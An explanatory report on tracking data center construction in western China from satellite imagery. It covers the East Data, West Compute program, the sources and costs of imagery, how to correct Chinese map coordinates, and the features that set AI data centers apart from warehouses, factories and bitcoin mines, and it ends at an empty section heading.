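# Satellite monitoring of data center construction in western China from open sources

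## Western China's data centers and the question put to satellite images

A data center is a building or campus that holds servers and the equipment to power and cool them. Since the early 2010s, Chinese telecom carriers and internet companies have built many of theirs inland, far from the coastal cities where most of their customers are. Building began early in Inner Mongolia and Guizhou, followed by Ningxia and later Qinghai and Xinjiang. Some of the newer buildings hold AI chips, the specialized processors used to train and run AI models. Outsiders can check little of this on the ground, so researchers and journalists follow the construction in satellite images, which they read alongside tenders, company filings and local government notices.

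The American research group Epoch AI runs a public tracker, *AI data centers*, which covered 86 sites in September 2026, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualization of the same data, shows only three of them in China and attributes the low number to the limits of what open sources can verify. Much of what outsiders believe about Chinese AI data centers therefore rests on a few well-studied places. One is Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI estimates has 7% of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

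People want to learn from satellite images how much AI computing China is adding in the west and what it is for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes a hypothetical future in which the United States and China each consolidate their AI companies and launch a national AI project. If China did that, a burst of data center construction in the west might be among the first signs visible from outside the country. But China has been building data centers there for over a decade for more ordinary reasons, and an analyst who doesn't know those reasons could easily confuse ordinary construction with a national AI project.

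### Why companies build inland

Electricity is the main reason for building data centers in western China. Servers run day and night, and the west has strong wind, plenty of sun and land to spare. Inner Mongolia and Xinjiang are also among China's largest coal producers. Cool, dry air reduces the energy needed for cooling. Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* describes Inner Mongolia in these terms. It also reports that in Zhangbei county, in neighboring Hebei, the local government encouraged the construction of wind turbines and solar arrays near the data centers.

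Coal supplies 61% of China's electricity, according to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), a study of Chinese data center policy for an Estonian think tank. The central government wants new data centers in its designated inland and coastal hubs to get more than 80% of their electricity from green sources, but it has proved difficult to monitor where the electricity comes from.

The cost of sending data over long distances offsets part of the saving. Hanso puts the price of a private one-gigabit-per-second line at about 160,000 yuan a month, and for some computing tasks the line makes up 75% of the total cost. Data from Qingyang, in Gansu, travel west to Lanzhou before heading toward the coast. Western sites are therefore better suited to work that can wait, such as storage or training AI models, than to work where users expect an instant reply.

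### East Data, West Compute

In February 2022 the Chinese government launched East Data, West Compute, a national program that steers data centers to designated places. Hanso sets it beside three older schemes that move water, electricity and gas across the country. The program names eight hubs, which are broad regions, and within them ten clusters, the particular districts where the building happens. (English-language accounts sometimes run the two together and speak of ten hubs.)

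Three of the eight official hubs lie in the east: Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta, and Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao. The other five are Chengdu-Chongqing, Gansu, Inner Mongolia (with a cluster at Horinger), Guizhou (Gui'an) and Ningxia (Zhongwei). Qinghai and Xinjiang are not official hubs.

Hub status is a weaker guide to construction than it looks. Some of the data centers in the hubs predate the program by years. According to Sinocities, China Telecom began work at Horinger in 2011 and Guizhou started courting data centers in 2013. The program left out Xinjiang at its launch, but Hanso found numerous projects there with some tie to it, including a 2.3-billion-yuan data center in Shuanghe, a city 50 km from the border with Kazakhstan. The Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state organization that runs towns, farms and companies, oversees that project. In 2025 it was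 responsible for 37 data centers in the region and had another ten under construction. Press reports that year also placed sites with Nvidia chips in Xinjiang and Qinghai.

### What an AI data center looks like from above

The largest structure on the site is normally the data hall, which holds the server racks. Its roof is flat or nearly flat, and often white to reflect the sun. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a 2026 study by a trained imagery analyst, warns that a warehouse can have the same outline. Trucks and loading bays around the edges, with no other equipment, suggest a warehouse. For scale, the developer of a data center at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates announced 20 halls of 5 megawatts (MW) each on 100,000 square meters.

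Analysts recognize a data center mostly by the equipment around the hall. A substation lowers the voltage of the grid supply. Outdoors, it looks like a gray lot with transformers and thin steel frames, but operators sometimes put it inside a building, especially in hot, dry places, and an analyst may then miss it. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, one substation supplies 142 MW. Backup generators, usually diesel, take over when the grid fails. They look like rows of narrow containers along the hall and have no fans on top.

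Fans are part of the cooling plant, which removes the heat that servers produce from nearly all the electricity they use. Cooling towers remove heat by evaporating water, and each has a few large fans. Chillers cool the water or refrigerant used to cool the servers. Air-cooled chillers stand outdoors and have visible rows of small fans, while water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, out of sight. Because the cooling has to keep up with the heat, analysts can use it to estimate the site's power.

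Some sites also have their own power plants. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain*, an annotated satellite view of a data center in Utah, marks the building, substation, on-site power, backup power and cooling. It also shows colored streaks on many of the cooling fans, caused by the fans' motion. Epoch AI takes these streaks, together with cars parked at the entrances, as strong evidence that two buildings are running.

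### Megawatts, chips and petaflops

IT power is the electrical capacity available to servers and network equipment. Total facility power adds cooling, lighting and power conversion losses. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is total facility power divided by IT power. The East Data, West Compute target for the west is a PUE below 1.2, so a site with 100 MW of IT power should draw less than 120 MW. PUE is normally averaged over a year. Peak PUE compares the two capacities and tends to be higher, because the cooling plant must be sized for the hottest afternoon. An announcement of "100 MW" that does not specify IT or total power leaves an uncertainty of about a fifth, on top of any uncertainty from the images.

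AI chips are usually measured against Nvidia's H100, an AI processor from 2022. An H100-equivalent (H100e) count is the number of H100s that would match a given set of chips in peak 8-bit operations per second. One H100 draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, as Scher and colleagues (2025) note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The rest of the server and the network also need power, so the total is closer to one kilowatt per chip. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate that 10,000 H100e need about 10 MW.

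That ratio varies between sites. Epoch AI estimates that a Google site in Omaha has 237 MW of IT power and 199,000 H100e, or 1.2 kilowatts per H100e. For Meta's Eagle Mountain site, it estimates 133 MW and 151,000 H100e, or 0.9 kilowatts each. Chips differ in how much computing they provide per watt, so anyone converting megawatts into a number of chips has to assume which chips are inside.

Chinese officials tend to report computing capacity in petaflops. A petaflop is 10^15 operations per second, and an exaflop is a thousand petaflops. A chip performs many more operations per second on short, imprecise numbers than on long ones, but official figures often omit the number format. If the Shuanghe project's planned 5,000 petaflops refers to 8-bit operations, about 2,500 H100s would supply it. An H100 performs 16-bit operations at half that speed, so the same figure in 16-bit would require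 about 5,000, and in 32-bit many times more. National targets use the 32-bit format and Ningxia has reported in 16-bit, so regional totals can't be meaningfully added without converting them to the same format.

### A national effort and a commercial buildout

In a *consolidated national effort*, the state pools a large share of the country's AI chips for one AI project. In a *commercial buildout*, cloud companies, telecom carriers and landlords build data centers for themselves or their tenants. A buildout still counts as commercial if the state subsidizes or owns the builders.

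State ownership and subsidy don't show that a data center is part of a national AI project, because ordinary commercial data centers can have them too. China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom are state-owned and among the program's largest investors, and they rent capacity to customers as carriers elsewhere do. State banks have planned data centers at Horinger for their own business. Hanso reports that central government funds and long-term treasury bonds finance the national data infrastructure, yet investors in the same hubs include Tencent, NetEase and, in Ningxia, Amazon Web Services. Apple put its first Chinese data center in Guizhou to keep Chinese users' data in the country, as the law requires. Private ownership wouldn't rule out a national effort either, since a government could direct private companies to hand over their chips.

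Local subsidies have also led to some odd construction. Hanso cites reporting that struggling property investors put money into data centers while officials exploited the system to get grants. Hanso also cites an industry association's finding that only 34 to 41% of rack space was in use in the Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei clusters. Zhongwei now rewards builders only once they have found clients and installed the equipment. The low usage is more consistent with a rush for subsidies than with a state desperate for computing power, but the evidence is weak because rack space also covers ordinary servers, and an empty rack may never have had an AI chip assigned to it.

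The program resembles pooling in that it aims to build a single national computing network that would send tasks to whichever site has room. Such a network would still serve thousands of unrelated users, from city governments to food-safety monitors, so it would not meet the definition. By Hanso's account, it works poorly so far, with mismatched hardware and software from site to site. A working network would still make consolidation easier, because the state could change who gets the chips without building anything, and satellite images would not show the change.

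### How much the images can show

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research the computing behind AI, argued in late 2024 that satellite images have limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), they argued that the number of chips, the type of chip and the power consumption are difficult to determine from an image.

The FAS study acknowledges that cameras of this kind cannot see through roofs, but argues that images can verify visible infrastructure and construction progress, and can support broad estimates of capacity. Ajman is the evidence that images can verify progress. On April 21, 2025, the developer announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and what look like the steel frames were only nearing completion in August. The study notes that the company may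 have meant something else by "steel structures". Even so, anyone with the images would have known not to expect the opening that the company had first promised for the third quarter of 2025.

The evidence on capacity is more mixed. FAS reports that Epoch AI's cooling method gives a range of roughly 200 to 500 MW for Colossus, which includes the published figure of 300 MW. A range that wide would distinguish a 300 MW site from a 30 MW one, but not from a 400 MW one.

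The chips add further uncertainty. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computing per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year, so a two-year difference in chip age alone changes a given site's computing capacity by a factor of about 2.5. They add that more than 80% of data center electricity in 2024 went to work other than AI. Heim and Pilz therefore seem right about chips, and FAS seems right that power is less hidden than they suggested. Estimates this rough should still help detect a national effort, since pooling much of the country's AI chips on one campus ought to stand out by more than a factor of two or three. They are much less useful for telling whether a particular hall holds Nvidia or Huawei hardware.

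The literature disagrees more about whether satellite images can find data centers in the first place. Wasil, Reed, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, expect remote sensing to reveal even undeclared data centers and consider infrared images of waste heat promising. FAS considers ordinary images poorly suited to finding unknown data centers and recommends them for sites whose location the analyst already knows, preferably those of 50 to 100 MW or more. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 MW, based on a single open study whose image classifier detected every data center in its sample above that size and missed the four below it. They also cite an estimate from Pilz and Heim's *Compute at Scale* (2023) of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide. This is probably an undercount, partly because it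 omits Chinese facilities. A project like Shuanghe's would need 5 or 6 MW if its petaflops are 16-bit and its chips are about as efficient as H100s, so a search that began with images alone could well miss it.

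## Choosing satellite images

Free satellite images usually show when a data center site was cleared and when the halls got their roofs. Counting the cooling equipment added afterward takes sharper images, which cost money, so it helps to decide what each image is for before buying it.

Resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. At 10 meters, a data hall 200 meters long and 100 meters wide fills about 200 pixels, but a chiller the size of a shipping container is narrower than one pixel. At 30 centimeters, the same chiller is about eight pixels wide, and a one-meter fan is about three pixels across. At 50 centimeters, the fan is only two pixels across, and a row of fans starts to blur into a gray strip.

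### Free images

The European Union's Sentinel-2 satellites pass over each place every five days and supply free images at 10-meter resolution. *Using Satellite Imagery for Data Center and Land Use Tracking* (2026), a recorded training session from the Center for Progressive Reform, compares two Sentinel-2 images, taken a year apart, of an Amazon site in North Carolina. The earlier image shows trees where the later one shows what is probably bare soil. The presenter's download script takes three to five minutes to retrieve a before-and-after pair, and a square six kilometers on each side would hold most campuses.

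Much of western China is treeless. On dry steppe or gravel desert, cleared ground can look much like the land around it, so straight edges and new roads are probably better signs of construction than a change of color.

The Ajman site in the FAS study illustrates what 10-meter imagery can and can't show. A Sentinel-2 image from October 14, 2024, a day before the developer announced the project, shows the outline of the site and a dark line inside it. That was enough to confirm that work had begun, but only a sharper Google Earth image from a month later showed that the line was the beginning of a paved road.

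Google Earth is also free, and many of its images are sharp enough to show substations and cooling towers. But users can't choose the dates, and the program doesn't display the exact resolution. The gaps between the six Google Earth images in the Ajman study range from 13 days to more than six months. Google Earth is therefore better for reconstructing a site's history than for monitoring ongoing construction. An old image taken before the roof was built may show the floor layout.

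### Paid images

Buyers can order an existing image from an archive or pay a company to point a satellite at the site (tasking). FAS puts prices at about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. It considers a resolution of 50 centimeters enough to identify halls, substations and generators, but finds that the small fans on air-cooled chillers generally show up only in images finer than 30 centimeters. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a similar threshold of 30 centimeters or less for counting fans, and Epoch AI needs those counts to estimate power. It mostly buys images through the reseller SkyWatch, from operators such as Airbus and Vantor (formerly Maxar).

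SkyWatch advertises 15-centimeter "HD" images for little more than the price of ordinary ones. HD satellite images are generally 30-centimeter images that software has sharpened. Sharpening may make the edges of a fan look cleaner, but it can't recover a fan that isn't visible in the original image.

EOS Data Analytics' *EOSDA High Resolution Imagery Price List* covers archive images from several operators, including images from two Chinese satellites with 30-centimeter resolution. The table compares some of these offers with the free images.

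| Images | Resolution | Possible revisit | Price per km² | Smallest order | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2 | 10 m | 5 days | Free | None | Center for Progressive Reform |
| Google Earth | Varies | User can't choose | Free | None | FAS |
| Beijing-3B (Chinese) | 30 cm | 5 days | $16 archive | 15 km² | EOS Data Analytics |
| SuperView NEO-1 (Chinese) | 30 cm | Daily | $20 archive | 25 km² | EOS Data Analytics |
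| BlackSky Generation 3 | 35 cm | 15 times a day | $550 per archive scene | About 18 km² | EOS Data Analytics |
| HD optical | 15 cm | Depends on satellite | From $25 archive, $30 new | 1 km² | SkyWatch |

A satellite's revisit time is how often it could photograph a place. Commercial satellites mostly photograph what customers have asked for, so a satellite with a "daily" revisit time may have only a handful of archive images of a remote county. Customers can pay to get images quickly. *RESOLUTION, ACCURACY AND SCALE*, a Maxar sales brochure, offers guaranteed 30-centimeter images within 24 hours.

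The price per square kilometer can also be misleading because many sellers set a minimum order. Bellingcat, an investigative journalism group, says the minimum is usually 5 to 25 square kilometers.

The viewing angle also affects what is visible in an image. *Imagery Pricing* (2026), from the American reseller Land Info, lists a default limit of 20 degrees from vertical. At that angle, a hall 20 meters high appears to lean by about 7 meters, enough to hide a row of chillers along one wall. A 15-degree limit costs $2 more per square kilometer and reduces the lean to about 5 meters.

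### Radar, heat and night lights

Radar satellites send out microwaves and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. A steel frame on previously empty ground returns a strong echo. Europe's Sentinel-1 satellites supply free radar images that are somewhat coarser than Sentinel-2's, while commercial radar images are much sharper. SkyFi's *Pricing August 2025* (2025) lists archive scenes of 5 by 5 kilometers from the Finnish operator ICEYE at $450. New scenes, at resolutions of 0.5 to 1 meter, cost between $1,450 and $3,675. In November 2026, ICEYE announced a satellite designed for images as fine as 11 centimeters (Jewett, *Iceye's Fifth Generation SAR Satellite Built for 11cm Resolution*, 2026).

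Radar images are hard to read. Tall structures seem to lean toward the satellite, and glare from metal equipment can hide nearby objects. FAS lists the value of radar for tracking data centers as a question for further research. For now, it seems safest to use radar to confirm that a building has gone up, not to count the equipment beside it.

Thermal infrared cameras record heat, which could show whether a finished building is running. Epoch AI sometimes uses drones for this, but an outside analyst probably can't fly one over Xinjiang. Free thermal images from the American Landsat satellites have pixels about 100 meters wide, too coarse to distinguish a chiller from a data hall. On March 30, 2026, the British company SatVu launched HotSat-2, a thermal imaging satellite with a resolution of up to 3.5 meters.

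SatVu markets the satellite to people who want to know when a data center starts up. The company argues in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) that heat from chillers and substations often reveals the start days or weeks before an announcement. Its example is an image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. SatVu said the image showed which parts of the site were active and which were dormant, according to Lagonsin's *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (2026). A bitcoin mine is a fair stand-in for an AI data center, since both house many chips that give off heat. But the interpretation is SatVu's own, and the image is old. It came from HotSat-1, whose camera later failed, according to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*.

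SatVu has since published HotSat-2 images, but apparently none of a data center as of early December 2026. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) presents images of a Cuban refinery, an Indian refinery and an Australian gas plant. The Cuban image dates from April 25, two days before the government announced the refinery's first products from domestic crude. SatVu began commercial operations in late June, and SatNow's *SatVu Begins Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Imaging Satellite* lists the same Cuban refinery, a South African synthetic fuel plant and the city of Riyadh as examples.

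The refinery result is encouraging, but a refinery's furnaces are far hotter than the air leaving a chiller. *Satellite*, the World Meteorological Organization's catalog entry for HotSat-2, lists a noon crossing, when the sun has heated every roof in view. The satellite should also pass near midnight on the other half of its orbit, and night images are probably better for a data center. One satellite also can't monitor a site continuously. SatVu's *Building-Level Thermal Intelligence in the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes 10 to 20 revisits a day as a goal the company is still working toward.

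American weather satellites record lights on the ground every night, and the data are free. Each pixel is about 750 meters wide, so even a large campus covers only a few, and light from a nearby town or highway can spill into them. No light from the servers escapes the building. A new bright patch in the desert might come from floodlights at a construction site, a mine or a toll station, so it is at most a reason to look at a sharper image.

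### Cloud, snow and low sun

Guizhou is so overcast that, according to a Chinese saying, it never gets three clear days in a row. Sentinel-2 passes over about 73 times a year. If one pass in six gave a clear view of a site in Gui'an, an analyst would have about 12 usable images a year, and several might fall in the same clear spell. The Center for Progressive Reform's script can blend several cloudy images into one clear one, but the blend has no single date. A roof that appears in a three-month blend could have gone up at any time in those three months, so it's better to keep the separate images as well.

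Cloud may also hide part of a purchased image. Land Info treats a new image as acceptable if cloud covers no more than 15% of it. In an order of 25 square kilometers, that allows 3.75 square kilometers of cloud, which could cover every hall on the campus. A limit of 5% costs $20 more per square kilometer. Bellingcat notes that SkyFi's free previews of archive images, although very coarse, are usually good enough to check for cloud before buying.

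Skies over Inner Mongolia, Ningxia and Xinjiang are clearer, but snow can hide fresh earthworks and make a white roof hard to distinguish from its surroundings. Analysts may miss little earthmoving as a result, because frozen ground slows it in the same months. Spring dust storms blur images for days at a time, and dust that settles on roofs can make a finished hall look like bare ground in a 10-meter image. If a building seems to disappear in January or April, an analyst should wait for the next clear image before drawing any conclusion.

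Low winter sun makes equipment harder to count because buildings cast longer shadows. At Horinger, about 40 degrees north, the noon sun stands about 73 degrees above the horizon in late June and 26 degrees in late December. A hall 20 meters high therefore casts a noon shadow of about 6 meters in June and 41 meters in December. Most imaging satellites pass in mid-morning or early afternoon, when winter shadows are even longer, and chillers along the north wall may be in shadow. Summer images are therefore better for counting fans at northern sites. Winter shadows are useful for measuring a building's height, which equals the length of its shadow on level ground multiplied by the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon.

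### Buying and publishing images of China

Western companies' satellite images of Chinese data centers reach the public. For example, FAS reproduces a November 2024 Airbus image of Alibaba's Zhangbei data center, taken from Google Earth. American operators' licenses let the US government restrict what they collect or release, so access could shrink in a crisis, when analysts would most want it.

Price may be a more common obstacle. Land Info's *Buying Satellite Imagery* lists an 80% "high demand" surcharge on new and recent 30-centimeter images of "select geographies". A buyer should ask whether western China is one of them.

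Chinese satellites are among the cheapest sources of 30-centimeter images, but a foreign buyer should ask before ordering whether their operators will sell images of Chinese territory abroad. A Chinese company would also learn from the order which site interests the buyer. In China, rules from 2011 limit satellite images in public use to a resolution of half a meter. Those rules matter more to a Chinese co-author or partner newsroom than to a publisher in London, and anyone working with such a partner should check the current version.

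Buying an image doesn't always include the right to publish it. Land Info's default license covers internal use by a single user, and adding users costs more. A journalist should settle publication rights before ordering.

### What a year's watch costs

For example, an analyst monitoring a 10-square-kilometer campus in Inner Mongolia where construction is about to start could check two free sources, Sentinel-2 every five days and Google Earth once a month, and buy four images during the year. Two would be archive images, a baseline from before construction and one from soon after the halls get their roofs. The other two would be new images, taken when cooling units start to appear and when outdoor work seems to have stopped.

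SkyWatch lists archive images at 30 to 49 centimeter resolution from $19 per square kilometer, so the archive pair costs $380. The new pair costs $600 at $30 per square kilometer, which brings the total for the year to $980. Buying a new image every month would cost $3,600, and most of those images would show little that wasn't already visible in Sentinel-2 images.

The total depends heavily on the seller's terms. If each order had to cover at least 25 square kilometers, the same four images would cost $2,450. An 80% surcharge on all of them would raise that to $4,410, and limiting cloud cover to 5% in the new pair would add $1,000, bringing the total to about $5,400. The total could also be lower, because much of a large campus is often empty land. If the halls and their cooling plant occupy only 2 square kilometers, and the seller accepts an order that small, the four images would cost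 $196.

The same monitoring in Guizhou would probably require radar. Two new ICEYE scenes at 1-meter resolution would add $2,900, bringing the basic budget to $3,880. The analyst could also use an image from SatVu's HotSat-2 at the end of the year to check whether the campus had started operating. Each SatVu image covers 16 square kilometers, so a single image could cover the whole site, but the analyst would have to request a quote and treat the result as experimental.

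Recent high-resolution images seem affordable for monitoring a single campus if the analyst uses free images to decide when to buy them, although FAS describes them as often prohibitively expensive. Doing the same for 50 campuses would cost between $49,000 and about $270,000 a year, which is more than most newsrooms can afford.

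## Finding a site and confirming that it is an AI data center

Most searches start with written sources. After reading that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI looked over much of the county in Google Earth and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. Zooming in showed buildings that could be data centers, and Epoch AI confirmed that they were by matching them to an Amazon data center it had already identified in Indiana.

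The same sequence works in western China, although the documents are different and the coordinates need more care.

### From a lead to a county

A useful lead names a company and a place. In China, it might come from a tender for servers, an investment approval, a company statement or a news item. Tenders were among the sources for the 2025 reports about Xinjiang. It helps to search in Chinese for both *shuju zhongxin* (数据中心), the ordinary term for a data center, and *zhisuan zhongxin* (智算中心, "intelligent computing center"), a common name for sites meant for AI.

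Environmental paperwork can be even more useful, because it often describes the layout. In January 2025 an engineering institute wrote to Guiyang's water bureau about erosion control at the Southern Energy Big Data Center in Gui'an. The letter, 中国电建集团贵阳勘测设计研究院's *关于报送《南方能源大数据中心项目水土保持方案报告书技术评审意见》的函* (2025), gives the site's coordinates and area (9.88 hectares) and lists its buildings, including four data center halls in two phases. Work on the first phase began in September 2023, and the developer expected to finish the second in December 2027. An analyst can use these details to locate the site, choose which years of images to check and compare the images with the planned buildings.

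The letter also leads to a second site. The builders agreed to send 33,700 cubic meters of leftover earth to a Huawei Cloud project for use as fill. Similarly, while searching for one of Meta's data centers in Ohio, Epoch AI found Amazon and Microsoft sites in the same business park.

Many leads name only a province, but the company's name can narrow the search. According to Sinocities, state-owned carriers and banks dominate at Horinger, and most of the projects announced in Zhongwei belong to the three big carriers. Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia between Hohhot and Zhangjiakou, has drawn more private investment, including from Apple, Huawei and the video company Kuaishou. These patterns come from news reports and corporate announcements, and construction had not started on some of the announced projects, so the sites still need to be checked.

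### Correcting Chinese map coordinates

A point copied from a Chinese map app into Google Earth will land in the wrong place because the two use different coordinate systems. Online maps in China use GCJ-02, which shifts every point by an amount that varies from place to place, usually a few hundred meters. Baidu's maps add a further shift. Google Earth and Sentinel-2 images use WGS-84, the same system as GPS.

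An environmental report on the substation at Huawei Cloud's AZ3 site in Gui'an, 贵州省水利水电勘测设计研究院's *贵安华为云数据中心 AZ3 马场区域一期项目 220kV 变电站工程环境影响评价报告表* (2025), gives the substation's location as 26°22′54.252″ N, 106°28′28.507″ E. If those are WGS-84 coordinates, the widely used open-source version of the GCJ-02 formula moves the point about 370 meters east and 370 meters south, a total shift of roughly 530 meters. The site covers about 25 hectares, the area of a square 500 meters on each side, so an uncorrected point could easily fall on a neighboring plot.

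Free converters remove the shift between Chinese maps and satellite images. Without one, an analyst can find a road junction near the site on both, measure the junction's displacement, and move the site's point back by the same amount. This works because the shift changes by less than about ten meters over a couple of kilometers.

Official filings generally use China's survey system, CGCS2000, which is close enough to WGS-84 to need no correction here. But whoever filled in the form may have copied the coordinates from a map app. If a filing doesn't name its system, it's best to plot the point with and without the correction and compare both positions with the written description. AZ3, for example, has Xing'an Avenue to its west and Jinpu Road to its south.

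Filings contain ordinary mistakes too. The Guizhou institute places the substation in the northwest corner of the site in one passage and on the northeast side in another. It also puts the nearest houses 290 meters from the substation, but the coordinates it lists for the two are about 380 meters apart. Asking a partner in China to check with GPS readings at the fence would be risky, because Chinese law sets fines for unauthorized surveying.

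### Scanning for cleared land

Once the search is narrowed to a county or park, the next step is to compare free satellite images from different dates, which the Center for Progressive Reform's script can do. Data centers are usually large enough to see in these images. Even the Southern Energy site, the smaller of the two in Gui'an, covers nearly 1,000 Sentinel-2 pixels.

In green places, a vegetation index can help detect construction. The usual one, NDVI, compares how much red and near-infrared light the ground reflects. It runs from −1 to 1, with higher values for dense vegetation. In *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers*, Janosov found a detectable break in the index at the time of construction at 19 sites. At 14 of them the index fell by at least 0.15, with a median drop of 0.35. The method should suit Guizhou if the analyst compares images from the same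 season. It is much less promising in the gravel deserts of Xinjiang, where the index often starts below 0.15, so it has little room to fall.

A scan of a fast-growing industrial park will probably find several clearings, most of them unrelated to data centers. An analyst can rule out many of them using the area and dates in the filing. If the search still fails, Epoch AI uses AI tools to look for further documents, which often contain a more precise address.

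Even a precise address can point to the wrong building. In *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), researchers checked American sites by matching addresses to building outlines and then reviewing high-resolution images by hand. They warn that an address may belong to another building on the campus, and that the image may predate the data center. In China, an address may be only a plot number and two road names, so examining the whole block seems sensible.

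The same researchers found that standardized buildings and campus layouts make it possible to confirm large American sites from images. An analyst of Chinese sites can do the same with a small library of each company's known buildings, which could start with Alibaba's data center at Zhangbei and the China Mobile and China Telecom campuses at Horinger. The comparison is more reliable when several details match, such as the spacing of the halls and the position of the generators. It identifies the company whose design the building follows, but a tenant may own the servers inside.

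### The three-feature test

Epoch AI uses three features that, in combination, distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory:

1. cooling equipment outside the building, on the ground or on the roof
2. rows of backup generators
3. a substation near the site

One feature alone is weak evidence. FAS notes, for instance, that a substation beside a data hall may serve an unrelated facility.

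In China the substation is often the hardest of the three to recognize, because many are inside plain rectangular buildings. Epoch AI advises looking for the power cables coming out, but even that might not work at AZ3. The equipment list for the substation there includes two connections for 220-kilovolt cables, so the supply probably arrives underground. The substation is designed as a two-story building, 15 meters high, with a footprint of about 5,500 square meters, and its transformers and their radiators are all indoors. From above, it could pass for an office or a small hall. Two possible clues are an overhead line that ends abruptly near the site and a large building without any cooling units.

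The environmental report is a better clue than either because it gives the combined capacity of the first three transformers as 300 megavolt-amperes, far more than a warehouse would need. The plans also include four halls and four generator platforms, which an analyst can look for in an image of the finished site.

A site under construction may fail the test because it is unfinished. Builders usually install the cooling units and generators late, so a hall without them could become a warehouse or a data center. It is better to label such a site "unconfirmed" and look again in a few months.

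### Warehouses, factories and ordinary data centers

Loading bays make warehouses the easiest to rule out. Factories are harder because many in western China use a lot of power, and some have their own cooling towers and substations. But factories also have to move and process materials, so tanks, pipe racks, chimneys, stockpiles and a steady flow of trucks suggest that a site is not a data center. Long rows of identical generators are evidence of a data center, because few factories have backup power for their entire load.

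Bitcoin mines are a closer match. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 American mines, the largest of which draws up to 500 MW. Mines can usually tolerate a power cut, so they tend to lack rows of backup generators. China banned bitcoin mining in 2021, but old mine buildings in Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia could still confuse an analyst who works from archive images.

Analysts can also compare the cooling equipment with the size of the building. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a 10 MW AI facility fits in about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. A row of cooling towers beside a small building is therefore suspicious, though a few air-cooled chillers are not, because hospitals and hotels have them too.

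Ordinary data centers are the hardest to rule out, since they can pass all three parts of the test. Epoch AI defines an AI data center as one or more nearby buildings with a common operator or hardware owner, running chips specialized for AI. As a rule of thumb, the buildings are less than 10 km apart, so several plots in Gui'an could count as one data center. No image can confirm which chips a building holds. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expresses doubt that satellites can tell AI data centers from others at all, and identifies cooling as the most likely difference.

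AI servers draw more power per rack, so an AI hall should have more cooling for its floor area than a storage hall. Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate works out to 5 kilowatts per square meter, but the announced figures for the Ajman site, which is also designed for AI, come to only 1 kilowatt per square meter. Part of that gap may come from differences in what each figure includes as floor area, but it is large enough to make any fixed threshold unreliable. Density can also vary within a campus, as at Horinger, where Huawei has a low-density North zone.

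Newer sites are more likely to be designed for AI, so Epoch AI mostly limits its tracker to sites that start operating in 2024 or later. An operator could still refit an older hall, though. Confirming that a data center is used for AI usually depends on text, such as a tender for AI servers or a company statement about the chips. Without such text, dense cooling on a recent building makes AI use plausible but doesn't establish it.

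### Designs that are hard to see

Some AI data centers have no obvious cooling equipment. Standard Amazon Web Services buildings, for example, have no clearly visible fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. Epoch AI expects this design to become less viable as chips produce more heat in less space. Amazon Web Services has invested in Ningxia, so the absence of visible fans on a building there doesn't prove that it holds no servers.

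Fresh-air cooling could cause the same problem. In cool, dry places an operator can draw outside air through filters in the walls, pass it over the servers and blow it out again. The openings face sideways, so they hardly appear in an image taken from straight above. An image taken at an angle may show them better, though it is worse for counting equipment. Fresh air suits ordinary servers better than the densest AI racks, which increasingly need liquid cooling and therefore some outdoor equipment to release the heat.

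Chinese operators often use the term "free cooling", which covers more than fresh-air cooling. At China Mobile's intelligent computing center in Guiyang, the compressors can switch off when the temperature falls below 14°C, a guide told Ohsem.me (2026). That is possible for nearly half the year. Even with the compressors off, the system has to release the servers' heat outdoors, so it should have equipment that a satellite can photograph.

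Tencent's Qixing data center in Gui'an is partly inside a mountain. The Guiyang municipal government's *Gui'an data center wins Tien-yow Jeme Civil Engineering Prize* (2024) describes equipment in excavated chambers, with wide vertical shafts that remove heat. DatacenterDynamics' *Tencent plans huge bomb shelter data center in Guizhou* mentions five entrances about 15 meters high. Tencent restored the vegetation on top, and according to Xinhua's *China turns ancient caves into big data treasury* (2023), the center looks like natural mountain caves from a distance.

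Only part of the site is hidden. Xinhua reports that it covers about 47 hectares and can hold 300,000 servers, only a sixth of them in the tunnels. Vertiv, one of the suppliers, also describes data halls outside the mountain. An analyst could therefore find the campus in satellite images but would miss up to 50,000 servers when estimating its capacity.

Old satellite images should help find tunnels, because digging them is hard to conceal. The Qixing tunnels have more than 30,000 square meters of floor space. If they average 10 meters high, the builders removed about 300,000 cubic meters of rock, more than twice the volume of earth and rock the Southern Energy project planned to dig. Spoil heaps, haul roads and tunnel entrances would have been visible for months. Once construction ends, the shaft openings may be the best remaining sign. None of this would reveal what kind of servers are inside,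 and Tencent says the tunnels are for storing its most important data.

### Automated detection

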